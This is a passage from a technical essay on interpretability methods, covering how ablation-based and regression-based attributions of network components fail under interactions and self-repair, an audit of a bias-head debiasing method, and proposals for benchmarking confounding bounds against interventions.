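When a researcher ablates one component, the others may take over its function, so the measured effect can be close to zero even if the component normally performs most of that function. To learn how components behave in combination, some researchers ablate many at once, in random sets, and estimate each one's effect by regression. Random selection removes omitted variable bias, so the coefficients barely change when the researcher adds controls. Almost any of these results would therefore count as robust under a coefficient-stability bound. But a component's coefficient can still differ greatly from the effect of removing it from the intact network, and from the effect it has on its own.

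### Regressing the output on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version of this experiment COAR, short for component attribution via regression. For a single input, such as a photograph, it has two steps:

1. Ablate a random set containing a fixed share of the components, record the output, and repeat this many thousands of times with new sets.
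2. Fit a linear regression that predicts the output from which components were kept.

Each component has a mask *m*, which is 1 when the researcher keeps the component and 0 when the researcher ablates it. The regression is

output ≈ b + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + w₃m₃ + …

The coefficient w₁ is the first component's score. The researcher predicts the effect of ablating a set of components by adding up their scores. Shah and colleagues mostly studied image classifiers, ablated a component by setting its weights to zero, and measured the output as the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit.

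They tested the scores on new random sets of the same size. The last two columns give the average correlation between predicted and actual outputs, first for COAR and then for scores from ablating one component at a time.

| Network | Components | Share ablated | Random sets | COAR | Single ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, small images | 2,306 filters | 10% | 50,000 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
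| ResNet-50, ImageNet photographs | 22,720 filters | 5% | 100,000 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet photographs | 82,944 rows of weights | 5% | 200,000 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

These scores are accurate enough to be useful. Shah and colleagues ablated eight filters that COAR had picked out, which lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on chain-link fences from 66% to 20% and left its overall accuracy about the same. But the correlation of 0.75 in the first network corresponds to an R-squared of only 0.56. The masks fully determine the output for a given photograph, and 50,000 runs are plenty to estimate 2,306 coefficients. Most of the remaining 44% of the variance must therefore come from interactions, where one component's effect depends on which others are present.

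Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model doesn't match the structure of a network, but defend using one because its predictions are accurate. The accuracy falls when more components are ablated in testing than in fitting. For the ResNet-50, the correlation was 0.65 with 5% of the filters ablated and 0.48 with 10%.

### Why adding controls changes nothing

Suppose a researcher regresses the output on m₁ and leaves out m₂. By the usual formula, the omitted variable bias is

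w₂ × cov(m₁, m₂) / var(m₁)

If the researcher decides separately and at random whether to keep each component, the covariance is zero, and so is the bias, no matter how important the second component is. The same holds for all the other components together, so a regression on m₁ alone gives the same coefficient, apart from sampling error, as a regression on all 2,306 masks.

COAR's masks are only nearly independent, because every random set of ablated components has the same size. Keeping one component makes it slightly more likely that any other is ablated, and the correlation between two components' masks is −1/(N − 1) for N components, or about −0.0004 in the ResNet-18. Leaving every other component out of the regression would lower a coefficient by the average of the others' coefficients, which is usually tiny compared with the scores that interest researchers. Because the set size is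 fixed, adding the same constant to every score and adjusting the intercept leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the data determine only the differences between scores.

### What the coefficient measures

The coefficient is an unbiased estimate of an average effect, but the average is over networks that are missing many of their parts. To compare this with other effects, suppose that components interact only in pairs. The terms of the output that involve the first component are

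m₁ × (β + γ₂m₂ + γ₃m₃ + …)

Here β is the component's effect when all the others are absent, and γ₂ is the change in that effect when the second component is present. Let G be the sum of all the γs, and let *p* be the probability of keeping each component. Every other mask averages *p*, and is independent of m₁, so the average of the bracket is β + pG. This gives three different effects for one component:

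| Experiment | Effect of the component |
|---|---|
| Random ablations with keep-probability *p* | β + pG |
| Removing the component from the intact network | β + G |
| Adding the component when all the others are absent | β |

They are equal only if G is zero. A negative G means that the component matters less when the others are present, for example because the others can do the same job. A positive G means that the component matters more when the others are present, because it depends on them.

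The experimenter chose the masks at random, so none of these differences comes from confounding. Each row answers a different causal question.

COAR keeps 90% or 95% of components, so its scores should be fairly close to single-ablation effects if interactions are modest. If only pairs of components interact, the gap is 0.1G or 0.05G, respectively. Yet single-ablation scores predicted the joint ablations much less well than COAR's scores did in all three networks. A component that interacts with thousands of others can have a large G even if each γ is small, and interactions among three or more components could widen the gap.

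### Two components, either of which is enough

Nobody seems to have applied Oster's method to ablation masks, but a network with two components is enough to work out what would happen. Suppose the output is 1 if either component is present and 0 if both are missing:

output = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

Here β is 1 and G is −1. The researcher keeps each component with probability 0.5, so all four combinations are equally common.

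| Regression | Coefficient on first component | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| First component only | 0.5 | 1/3 |
| Both components | 0.5 | 2/3 |

The variance of the output is 3/16, and each mask accounts for 1/16 of variance, which is where the thirds come from.

By the standards of applied economics, this is an excellent result. The control doubles R-squared, so it clearly matters to the outcome, and the coefficient doesn't move at all. With R-max at 1, Oster's approximation gives

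0.5 − δ × (0.5 − 0.5) × (1 − 2/3) / (2/3 − 1/3) = 0.5

for every value of delta. No amount of selection on hidden variables would remove the effect, and the range from delta of 0 to delta of 1 is the single point 0.5. But removing the first component from the intact network has an effect of 0, because the second one still produces the output. The first component's effect on its own is 1. The range includes neither.

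Oster's theorem requires that the controls be related to the cause and that the effect be the same in every case. Random masks violate both conditions, so this failure doesn't contradict the theorem. But the four numbers a researcher would put into the formula look ideal, and the formula still produces a result.

The researcher couldn't even tell from the regression whether the components are substitutes or complements. Suppose instead that the output is 1 only if both components are present. The coefficient is again 0.5 with and without the control, and R-squared again rises from 1/3 to 2/3. But removing the first component from the intact network now has an effect of 1, and the component has no effect on its own.

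Adding the product of the masks to the regression brings R-squared to 1 however the researcher codes the masks, but the coefficient on the first component depends on the coding. In the network where either component is enough, the coefficient is 1 if zero means "ablated", which is the effect of the first component when the second is absent. It is 0 if zero means "kept", which is the effect when the second is present. If the researcher subtracts each mask's average before multiplying, it is 0.5, which is the effect when the second is present half the time.

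### Measuring at two keep-probabilities

A more promising approach is to vary *p*. The coefficient β + pG is linear in *p*, so measurements at two different values of *p* determine both β and G. The second measurement takes the least compute at *p* = 1, where the experiment ablates one component from the intact network.

In the example where either component is enough, the effect is 0.5 at *p* = 0.5 and 0 at *p* = 1. The line falls by 0.5 over half the range, so G is −1. Extending it back to *p* = 0 gives β = 1, and both values are correct.

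Linear extrapolation to *p* = 0 no longer works with three interchangeable components, any one of which is enough. The first component matters only when the other two are both missing, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Its coefficient is therefore 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and 0 at *p* = 1. The line through these points reaches 0.5 at *p* = 0, but the component's true effect on its own is 1.

The line misses because the coefficient is now a curve, 1 − 2p + p², whose last term comes from a three-way interaction. A measurement at a third keep-probability would recover the curve. In a network with *n* components, all *n* can interact. The coefficient is then a polynomial in *p* of degree *n* − 1, and determining it takes measurements at *n* different keep-probabilities. Extending such a curve beyond the measured points also magnifies small errors.

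Redundancy also quickly becomes invisible as the number of interchangeable components grows. With 11, the coefficient at *p* = 0.5 is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, although each component could produce the whole output alone. The example uses 11 because the circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small has three main heads for its final step and eight backups.

### Self-repair in language models

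Backup components in real networks are not perfectly interchangeable. In GPT-2 small, three heads called name movers copy the indirect object's name to the output. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ablated all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, and the logit difference fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. The eight backup heads raised their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups together with the name movers did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

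Researchers call this compensation by later components self-repair. To check that the backups were responsible, Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers again but froze the backups at their normal outputs. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. They also prove that a dormant backup and a component that does nothing can have identical activations, gradients and single-ablation effects in the intact network, so no score based only on those quantities can distinguish them.

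*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured something close to the effects β + G and β for each head in the same model. For the first, they ran the model on a normal sentence and patched in one head's activation from a sentence with three unrelated names. For the second, they ran the model on the three-name sentence and restored that head's activation from the normal sentence. For the name mover L9H9 (head 9 of layer 9), the first effect was 0.29 and the second was 2.58. The most influential head by the second measure ranked 12th of 144 by the first.

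Nine heads that detect the repeated name, or pass information about it forward, showed the opposite pattern. They had almost no effect when restored by themselves, because later heads had no other information to use, but all nine ranked among the top 26 when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed them from the normal run. Ranking heads by only one of these effects would therefore miss some that rank high on the other.

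Compensation after ablation has been found in more than one circuit. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer of a language model was ablated during factual recall, another layer compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for it to learn backups. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text, focusing on the 2% of tokens where each head had the largest direct effect. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete, so ablating them still changed the logits by a small but noticeable amount.

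Single and joint ablations can give very different results. In small transformers trained to sort, Ye (2026), in *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, found a group of components that reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points when ablated singly and by 43.8 points when ablated together. The joint effect should be compared with the sum of the single effects. The paper instead uses their average when it describes the joint effect as 14 times what the individual results predict, so the excess is smaller than that and depends on how many components were in the group. In a vision model, *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* compared ablations with meaningless changes of the same size, and found that compensation depended on what the ablated block had computed, not on the size of the disturbance.

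### Backups and brakes

An ablation effect can be small even when no other component can do the ablated component's job. Suppose one head adds 3 to the logit difference, no other component can replace it, and a later head subtracts two-thirds of whatever it adds. Ablating the first head lowers the logit difference by only 1, because the later head no longer subtracts 2. Here β is 3 and G is −2.

GPT-2 small has two negative heads that push against the name the model is about to predict. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), they account for 39% of the self-repair after the name movers are ablated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' figures agree with that. When the name movers were ablated, one negative head, L10H7, went from lowering the logit difference by 1.25 to raising it by 0.27, a bigger change than any they report for a backup head. The ablation hardly changed the effects of three of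 the four backup heads that most resemble name movers.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair in general is the release of opposition that was there all along. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried about half of the answer. They then moved those neurons' activations gradually from their normal value (a dose of 1) to their value on the opposite statement (a dose of −1) and measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the answer. For a later neuron or direction *r*, the contribution was approximately

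contribution of *r* = own part + γ × dose

Ahmad and colleagues found nearly straight lines, whereas a backup that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a bend. Fits to three doses predicted the contributions at two doses in between, with an R-squared of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Of the 81 directions that the main neurons could influence, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those had a negative slope, meaning that these directions opposed the main neurons.

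The straight lines are good evidence for this task, but Ahmad and colleagues tested only true-or-false answers. They chose their 81 directions because those directions write words related to truth and falsity, which may well favour components that push for or against the answer. On indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same law.

A pairwise interaction would also produce a straight line in the dose, which would make it easier to recover β and G from two measurements. But in models with two main neurons, at least at low doses, weakening both moved the later components more than the sum of the effects of weakening each alone, which requires an interaction among three components.

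When components oppose each other, a larger ablation can do less harm than a smaller one. In Vaidyanathan and colleagues' experiment, ablating the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit raise the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact and lower it by 1.08 when the circuit is ablated, so no single coefficient, even a stable one, could describe their effect in both cases.

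### Fidelity depends on how much the experiment changes

The keep-probability is part of the intervention distribution, the rule by which the experimenter chooses what to change. Asiaee measured how much this choice matters in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network's second hidden layer has 512 units, and Asiaee made simplified versions with only 256.

Asiaee compared a simplified network with the original by drawing two images at random and running both networks on the first. Some of the 256 retained units in each network then received their activations from the second image. Each unit was swapped independently with the same probability. Fidelity is the share of trials in which the two networks still predicted the same digit.

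| How the network was simplified | Swap probability 0.1 | Swap probability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 0.990 | 0.689 |
| Merging units with learned linear maps | 0.984 | 0.559 |
| Removing random units | 0.954 | 0.521 |

A researcher who tested only the milder swaps could report 99% agreement, even though the same two networks disagree almost a third of the time when half the units are swapped. The swap probability can also change how methods compare. With 128 units retained, merging beat removing the least variable units by 0.956 to 0.917 at the lower swap probability, but the two were practically equal at the higher one, at 0.483 and 0.493.

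The fall doesn't prove that the units interact. Part of it could come from the design, because the original network also has 256 units that the experiment never swaps. At a swap probability of 0.5, the simplified network's layer is an even mixture of the two images, while three-quarters of the original's activations still come from the first image.

Asiaee's main contribution is a way to measure the uncertainty in such figures. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for a sample size fixed in advance. Researchers often check their results as they come in and stop when the results look good, which raises the error rate above 5%. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every trial, and with at least 95% probability *all* of these intervals contain the true value, so stopping early doesn't raise the error rate above 5%.

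The simplest version divides the 5% error allowance among all possible sample sizes. After *n* trials, the interval extends on either side of the estimate by

√( ln(2/δₙ) / (2n) ), where δₙ = 6 × 0.05 / (π²n²)

δₙ is a share of the error allowance and is unrelated to Oster's delta. The shares for all values of *n* add up to 0.05. After 5,000 trials, the half-width is 0.046, so the interval around 0.689 runs from about 0.64 to 0.74.

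A second version is based on betting. Each possible value of the fidelity is assigned an imaginary gambler, who starts with one coin and bets that the results will differ from that value. If the value is correct, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching 20 coins is at most 5%. The interval contains every value whose gambler has not reached 20 coins. This version needs fewer trials when the results vary little. It took 64 trials to establish that the fidelity of 0.990 was at least 0.90, compared with 1,141 for the simpler version.

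Neither version provides information about swaps the researcher didn't make, so Asiaee recommends reporting results for several intervention distributions. Asiaee also states that the method addresses estimation from limited data, not whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

High certified scores can also fail to distinguish between rival explanations. In GPT-2 small, Asiaee restored the normal activations of selected heads during runs on altered prompts. Restoring three name mover heads recovered 96.4% of the normal logit difference, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. The name movers act last, so their normal activations already reflect the earlier heads' normal output, whether or not those heads are also restored.

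### Shapley values

A component's effect depends on which other components are present, so one option is to average its effects. The Shapley value, from game theory, is the average change in output when the component is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the components one at a time. Ghorbani and Zou (2020) point out in *Neuron Shapley* that only this way of dividing up the total has three properties together. Components that never affect the output get zero, interchangeable components get equal shares, and the shares for two outputs add up when the outputs do.

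The Shapley value is also the average of the mask coefficient over all keep-probabilities from 0 to 1. With pairwise interactions, that average is β + G/2, so each component gets 0.5 whether either component is enough or both are needed. This is a reasonable way to divide credit fairly, but in both networks it wrongly predicts the effect of removing a component.

An exact calculation requires the output for all 2ⁿ sets of components, so researchers sample random orders instead. For a face classifier with 2,976 filters, Ghorbani and Zou found that simple sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. They reduced this to under 10,000 for most filters by concentrating on those that might belong in the top 100. They saved about as much again by skipping sets so small that the network no longer worked.

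In Inception-v3, an image classifier with 17,216 filters, removing the ten filters with the highest Shapley values lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters had no effect. Shapley values can evidently be used to find components that matter jointly, but they don't show how each one depends on the rest.

### Ranges over subsets

Reporting the smallest and largest effect across all sets of other components avoids the averaging. For either two-component network, the range is 0 to 1, which is wide but correct. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Roccotelli and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to the inputs to a prediction, recording each input's smallest effect, largest effect and effect on its own. In one example, each of three inputs has an effect of 0.5 when both of the others are present and 0 otherwise.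 Standard single-number measures of interaction give 0 or ±0.25 for a pair of these inputs, so they either miss the interaction or halve its size.

Computing an exact range takes as much computation as computing an exact Shapley value. For one head in the 26-head circuit, it requires testing about 34 million combinations of the other 25, and for one head among all 144, about 10⁴³ combinations. Random sampling can easily miss the extremes. If each ablation removes a random 10% of components, it will remove eight particular backups together only about once in 100 million attempts. The true range is therefore at least as wide as the sampled one and may be much wider.

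Researchers can search with fewer experiments if they already suspect which components are involved. Gong and colleagues fix a set to remove, such as the three name movers, and measure every other head's effect with that set present and absent. For the remaining 141 heads, this takes 284 versions of the network. The difference between a head's two effects includes all interactions, of any order, between that head and the removed set. Ranking heads by how much their effect grew separated the known backups from the other heads with an accuracy of 0.94, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best score from the intact network was 0.67.

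The method depends on choosing the right set of heads. When Gong and colleagues removed other groups of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the accuracy fell to 0.40. The scores had a positive rank correlation with an independent measure of repair in 11 of 12 further tests with other groups of heads, but the average correlation across all 12 was only 0.12.

### Limits on interaction

A third option resembles the bounds that economists use. The researcher assumes that the total interaction G lies between −L and L, and combines this with the mask coefficient θ:

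effect in the intact network: θ ± (1 − p)L

effect alone: θ ± pL

In the two-component networks, θ and *p* are both 0.5. With L = 1, both ranges run from 0 to 1 and contain the true effects, which Oster's formula missed. The formulas also cover interactions among three or more components, provided L limits how fast the coefficient can change as *p* changes. The bound requires no extra runs, but it depends entirely on L.

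A convenient assumption, similar in spirit to a delta of 1, would be that the interaction is no larger than the measured effect. It would fail badly for L9H9, where the interaction was −2.28 and the effect in the intact network was 0.29. A better limit might come from the network's curvature. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction between a component and the rest of the network is at most

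(change in the component) × (change in everything that bypasses it) × (maximum curvature)

where the changes are those caused by switching from one prompt to the other. Nobody knows the maximum curvature of a language model, but the formula explains why similar prompts produce smaller interactions. On a subject–verb agreement task where the two prompts differed by one word, ranking heads by their effect in the intact network gave almost the same order as ranking them by their effect alone, with a correlation of 0.996. On indirect object identification with three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

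Researchers often don't need to assume a limit on the total interaction, because they can measure it with only two extra runs per component. They can then report each component's effect in the intact network alongside its effect alone.

| Summary | Either is enough | Both are needed | Cost for *n* components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2ⁿ runs, or thousands of samples per component |
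| Range over all subsets | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 2ⁿ runs |
| Mask coefficient with G between −1 and 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | One mask regression and an argument for the limit |
| Intact and alone, side by side | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 2n + 2 runs |

The experiment in the last row takes little compute and distinguishes the two networks, but it covers only the extremes. Suppose a network has three components and produces its output when at least two are present. Removing one component from the intact network has no effect, and neither does adding one to an empty network. But when exactly one of the other two is present, adding or removing a component determines whether the network produces its output. Finding such cases requires searching the combinations between the extremes.

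## A correlational attribution tested by experiment

The earlier examples of heads whose recordings and ablations disagreed were hypothetical. *What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) reports a real case in which a correlation of −0.95 supported an explanation that a later experiment undermined. The paper audits a published method for finding the attention heads that make language models give socially biased answers.

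### Heads that seemed to follow response length

The method comes from Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing LLMs by Masking Unfairness-Driving Attention Heads*. They asked models to choose between two social groups, for example whether men or women are more trustworthy. Models picked a group much more often when told to answer directly than when told to think step by step. Another language model labelled each response fair or unfair, and counted refusals as fair. Han and colleagues then scored each head on each response:

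score = average over response tokens of max(0, head's output · reference direction)²

The reference direction comes from the first few tokens of the response, so a head scores highly if it pushes towards those tokens. Han and colleagues zeroed the heads that scored highly on unfair responses but not on fair ones. When the models answered single questions directly, the share of unfair responses fell from 58% to 28% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 32% to 11% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

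Alam repeated the procedure on the same two models with 60 questions and suspected that the score was measuring response length. Declining to choose a group takes more words than choosing one. In Qwen, fair responses averaged 105 tokens and unfair ones 35.

To test this, Alam made two maps of the heads. The fairness map compares each head's scores on unfair and fair responses, and the length map compares its scores on long and short responses, regardless of fairness. Across heads, the two maps had a correlation of −0.950 in Qwen and −0.768 in Llama, so heads that scored higher on unfair responses tended to score lower on long ones. Further controls seemed consistent with this, including one that scored only the first 12 tokens of every response. Alam also reports that the association strengthened when the prompt put less pressure on the model to choose. That is true of direct answers alone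 (from −0.725 to −0.970), but with both prompt styles pooled, the correlation weakened from −0.950 to −0.828.

All these controls used responses in which length and label nearly coincided. If almost every unfair response is short, splitting the responses by label or by length produces nearly the same two groups, so the two maps will agree regardless of what the heads compute.

### New prompts

Alam broke this link by asking the same questions with two more prompts, one requesting a detailed explanation and the other a single short sentence. The new prompts produced the long unfair responses and short fair ones that the original data lacked. Alam kept the same ten selected heads. The prediction, made beforehand, was that their score would track response length and be almost unrelated to the label.

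Over all 220 responses that received a label, the prediction about length looked right, with a rank correlation of −0.758. Within each prompt, the picture was different:

| Prompt | Responses | Correlation of score with length | Correlation of score with "unfair" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60 | −0.679 | 0.780 |
| Step by step | 40 | 0.224 | 0.615 |
| Detailed | 60 | −0.277 | 0.387 |
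| Terse | 60 | −0.025 | 0.725 |

Within the terse prompt, length explained 1% of the score's variance.

A pooled correlation combines differences within prompts with differences between them. Average length ranged from 10 tokens to about 384 across the four prompts, so nearly all the variation in length was between prompts. The pooled correlation is therefore closer to a comparison of four averages than of 220 responses. The prompt is a common cause because its wording affects the response's length and can also affect the heads directly. Prompt identity explained 64% of the score's variance, compared with 43% for length, 27% for the label and 52% for length and label together.

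Alam concludes that the length hypothesis is false, but the data support only the weaker conclusion that length is not the whole explanation. The standard deviation of length among terse responses was only about 6 tokens, so length could hardly have explained much there even if it matters over a wider range. The strong correlation with the label shows that something else affects the score when length barely changes.

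Alam also argues that the prompts' effects don't follow the order of response length. The effect was +0.54 for terse responses, −0.64 for detailed ones (about 165 tokens) and +0.48 for step-by-step ones. But Alam calls these partial effects, which suggests that they are what remains after a straight-line adjustment for length. The score could plausibly fall with length at first and then level off, because Alam scored at most the first 64 tokens. A straight line would then be too low at both ends and too high in the middle, which would produce the pattern Alam reports. The new prompts changed wording and format along with length, so the experiment can't determine which of these matters.

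### What ablating the heads did

Alam then ablated the selected heads and asked the model 80 new questions. Han and colleagues' description of the reference direction is ambiguous, so Alam tried two readings, one using the model's final layer and the other using each head's own layer.

| Model and reading | Unfair share before | Unfair share after | Fair to unfair | Unfair to fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
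| Qwen, final layer | 0.762 | 0.775 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen, own layer | 0.762 | 0.873 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama, own layer | 0.708 | 0.795 | 11 | 3 |
| Llama, final layer | 0.708 | 0.582 | not given | not given |

Only the last row shows the improvement the method is meant to produce, and Alam excluded it because 25 of the 80 responses were unclassifiable. A broken response can't favor either group, so damage to the model can look like a reduction in bias. The share of 0.582 covers only the classifiable responses. Counting the other 25 as "not unfair" would have lowered it to 0.40.

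For comparison, Alam ablated ten random sets of heads from the same layers, a matched control like Huang's. In the draws without too much broken output, the unfair share ranged from 0.641 to 1.000 in Qwen and from 0.603 to 0.886 in Llama. Han and colleagues had compared their heads with a single random baseline, whose result could have fallen anywhere in these ranges.

A null result may only mean that the experiment was too weak to detect an effect. As a positive control, Alam ablated the heads that scored highly on fair responses but not on unfair ones. This turned 8 refusals into choices in Qwen and 13 in Llama, with no changes in the other direction (combined p = 0.00003), so the experiment could detect effects of this size. In Qwen, however, three of the random sets removed more refusals than these heads did, and one removed all 19, so the result doesn't show that these heads specialise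 in refusal.

The audit has other limits. Han and colleagues used 2,516 questions and didn't state how many top-ranked heads they compared, so Alam had to choose a number. Alam also ran compressed 4-bit versions of the models and labelled responses with a set of rules, whose labels matched one human annotator's on 87% of a sample. Any of these differences could explain why Alam didn't reproduce the debiasing. But the attempt failed on both models, and it is now up to the method's supporters to show which difference matters.

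### What a bound would have said beforehand

A coefficient-stability bound on the effect of length needs the coefficient on length and the R-squared, each computed from the original responses with and without the label as a control. Alam reports none of these four numbers. The −0.950 can't replace them because it was computed across heads, not responses.

Alam's R-squared values for the four-prompt data do allow a calculation, although it comes too late to count as a forecast. With both variables measured in standard deviations, the coefficient in a regression with one predictor is the square root of R-squared, with the sign of the correlation. For length this is −√0.433 = −0.66. The label alone gives an R-squared of 0.273 and both together give 0.519. These values imply a correlation of −0.38 between length and label, and a coefficient on length of −0.54 after controlling for the label.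 (The equation has a second solution, but it would make the label's coefficient negative.)

| | R-max 0.675 (1.3 times 0.519) | R-max 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted coefficient if delta is 1 | −0.32 | 0.14 |
| Delta that removes the effect, exact equation | 1.56 | 0.86 |

The economists' convention of 1.3 sets R-max too low here, since adding prompt identity raises R-squared to 0.783, above that maximum. Under the convention, the effect of length would have counted as robust. With R-max at 1, which is right for a score that the prompt and response fully determine, the range for the effect runs from −0.54 to 0.14 and includes zero. A researcher who set R-max at 1 would have had good reason to distrust the length explanation, but no indication that the prompt was the missing variable.

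### A label with more than one meaning

Any part of the score that length doesn't explain could reflect whether the response names one of the groups, rather than whether it is unfair. This confounder is much harder to remove than length. Under Alam's labelling rules, a response can be labelled unfair only if it contains a group's name. Of the 60 terse responses, all 47 unfair ones named a group, and 12 of the 13 fair ones did not, because short refusals tend to say things like "not determined by gender". The correlation between the two yes/no variables (phi) is therefore 0.951.

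Adding the label to a regression on length raises R-squared to 0.550, adding the group mention instead raises it to 0.534, and adding both raises it to 0.558. The label and the group mention differ on only one response, the fair one that named a group, so the small differences in R-squared don't indicate which one the heads follow.

Delta can't help, because it concerns *unmeasured* variables, and a researcher has measured both the unfairness label and the group mention. Even with delta at zero, the regression could not show whether the heads respond to unfairness or to the names of groups. An ablation has the same problem, because if it changed the answer from "men" to a refusal, it would change the label and the group mention together.

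More fair responses that name the groups, such as "men and women are equally trustworthy", would separate these two variables, but they wouldn't settle what the label means. Under this rule, a model that picked a group at random would be labelled unfair every time, even though it had no preference between men and women. Whether making a choice counts as bias depends on the definition. Alam suggests fixing the candidate answers in advance and comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to them, which would at least show which group it favours.

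Such overlaps are common. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of a probe for parts of speech. A probe is a small classifier that reads a concept from a model's activations, and this one may instead detect how common a word is, since the two are correlated.

### LaLonde's test

Alam could check a correlation against an experiment on the same models. Economists seldom can, but Robert LaLonde did so in a well-known 1986 study that shows how to evaluate observational methods. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes the study. LaLonde used data from an American job-training programme that had assigned applicants at random. In the trial, training raised annual earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde then replaced the trial's control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard statistical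 adjustments of the time. The resulting estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative.

Later economists did better with a subset of the men, for whom the trial's estimate was $1,794. Imbens and Xu applied ten modern methods to this subset, and with one survey as the comparison group, several estimates came close to the trial's. They doubt that this shows the methods work. As a placebo test, they used the same methods to estimate the effect of training on earnings in 1975, before it began. The true effect is zero, but every estimate was large and negative. When they used the other survey and removed people without close counterparts, the methods largely agreed on a negative effect, while the trial's estimate was $306, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

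Language models allow a similar placebo test. In the usual design, a token position can receive information only from earlier positions, so an activation at a later position can't affect a prediction at an earlier one. Any such effect that a regression finds is bias.

Networks also provide a much better benchmark than LaLonde had. *A Python Library For Empirical Calibration* (2019) gives a 95% confidence interval of $479 to $3,110 for the trial's estimate of $1,794, so very different estimates are compatible with the trial. A researcher who intervenes on a network can measure the effect on each prompt exactly.

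### Scoring bounds against interventions

The same comparison could test bounds. A researcher would record many components' activity, use only those recordings to calculate a range for each component's effect, then intervene on each component and count how often the measured effect falls within its range. The intervention has to match the regression. If the coefficient describes a one-unit change in a head's activity, the researcher should change the activity by about that much on the same prompts, since zeroing the head would measure the effect of a different change.

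The invented examples from earlier, in which coefficient-stability ranges often missed the true effect, can't replace such a count because they were built to expose particular failures. Bounds on real components could miss the true effect more or less often.

A high count is easy to achieve with wide enough ranges. In the simulations reported in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026), the bounds never contained the true effect when the assumed strength of the omitted variable was too low. Adding ordinary sampling error made them contain it every time, even with an assumed strength of zero. A benchmark should therefore also report how wide the ranges are and how often they establish the sign of an effect. It should fix delta and R-max before anyone sees the interventions, or researchers could choose values that fit.

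Good coverage on tested cases would not give an upper bound on confounding elsewhere. *Hidden yet quantifiable* (2023) uses a trial to calculate a lower bound on the strength of confounding in an observational study, but *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* (2025) proves that experimental data can't give a useful upper bound. Strong confounding could affect a group too small to show up in the data. For a network, that group might be a rare type of prompt.

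### The nearest existing benchmarks

No published benchmark seems to score confounding bounds against interventions on a network's components. In economics, *Sensitivity Analysis for Treatment Effects in Difference-in-Differences Models using Riesz Representation* (2025) takes a step in this direction by applying an omitted-variable analysis to LaLonde's data. The closest work on language models tests single estimates instead of ranges, and changes concepts in the input instead of the model's components.

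*CEBaB* (2022) used restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one aspect, such as the opinion of the food. It compared the resulting change in a model's prediction with the effect estimated by various explanation methods, and reported "starkly negative results". In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) replaced the human editors with an explicit causal model. They changed one variable, let the change carry through to the variables it affects, and had GPT-4o write the new text. In their job-application dataset, for example, gender affects education and work experience.

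The paper's best method was a form of matching, which estimates a concept's effect by comparing each text with a similar one that differs in that concept. It put pairs of effects in the right order 74% of the time, compared with 49% for asking a language model to rewrite the text. This is encouraging for observational methods, but matching had an advantage because its comparison texts came from the same generator as the test texts.

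Other researchers have used ablations to test observational claims about components, though without bounding the confounding. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped heads that tended to focus on the same inputs, then ablated one group in each of five tests. In four tests, this did more damage than ablating random heads. In the fifth, on a model that routes each token through a few of many subnetworks, the grouping was well above chance, but ablating the group improved the model's predictions. One of the four successes is weaker evidence than the others because the model got only 1% of the answers right before the ablation.

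*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared the features a probe weights most heavily with those the model uses, and found an overlap of about 12%. Ablating features in both groups changed up to 27% of the model's outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on.

The interventions in such a benchmark would need checking too. *Refit the Probe* (2026) examines the common practice of deleting only the direction a probe has found. The information often survives in other directions, so the model's accuracy can stay high even if it depends on that information. More complete removal lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3%. A benchmark based on the single-direction test would have recorded effects close to zero and penalised any bound that correctly excluded zero.

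## What published studies disclose, and what a useful bound would report

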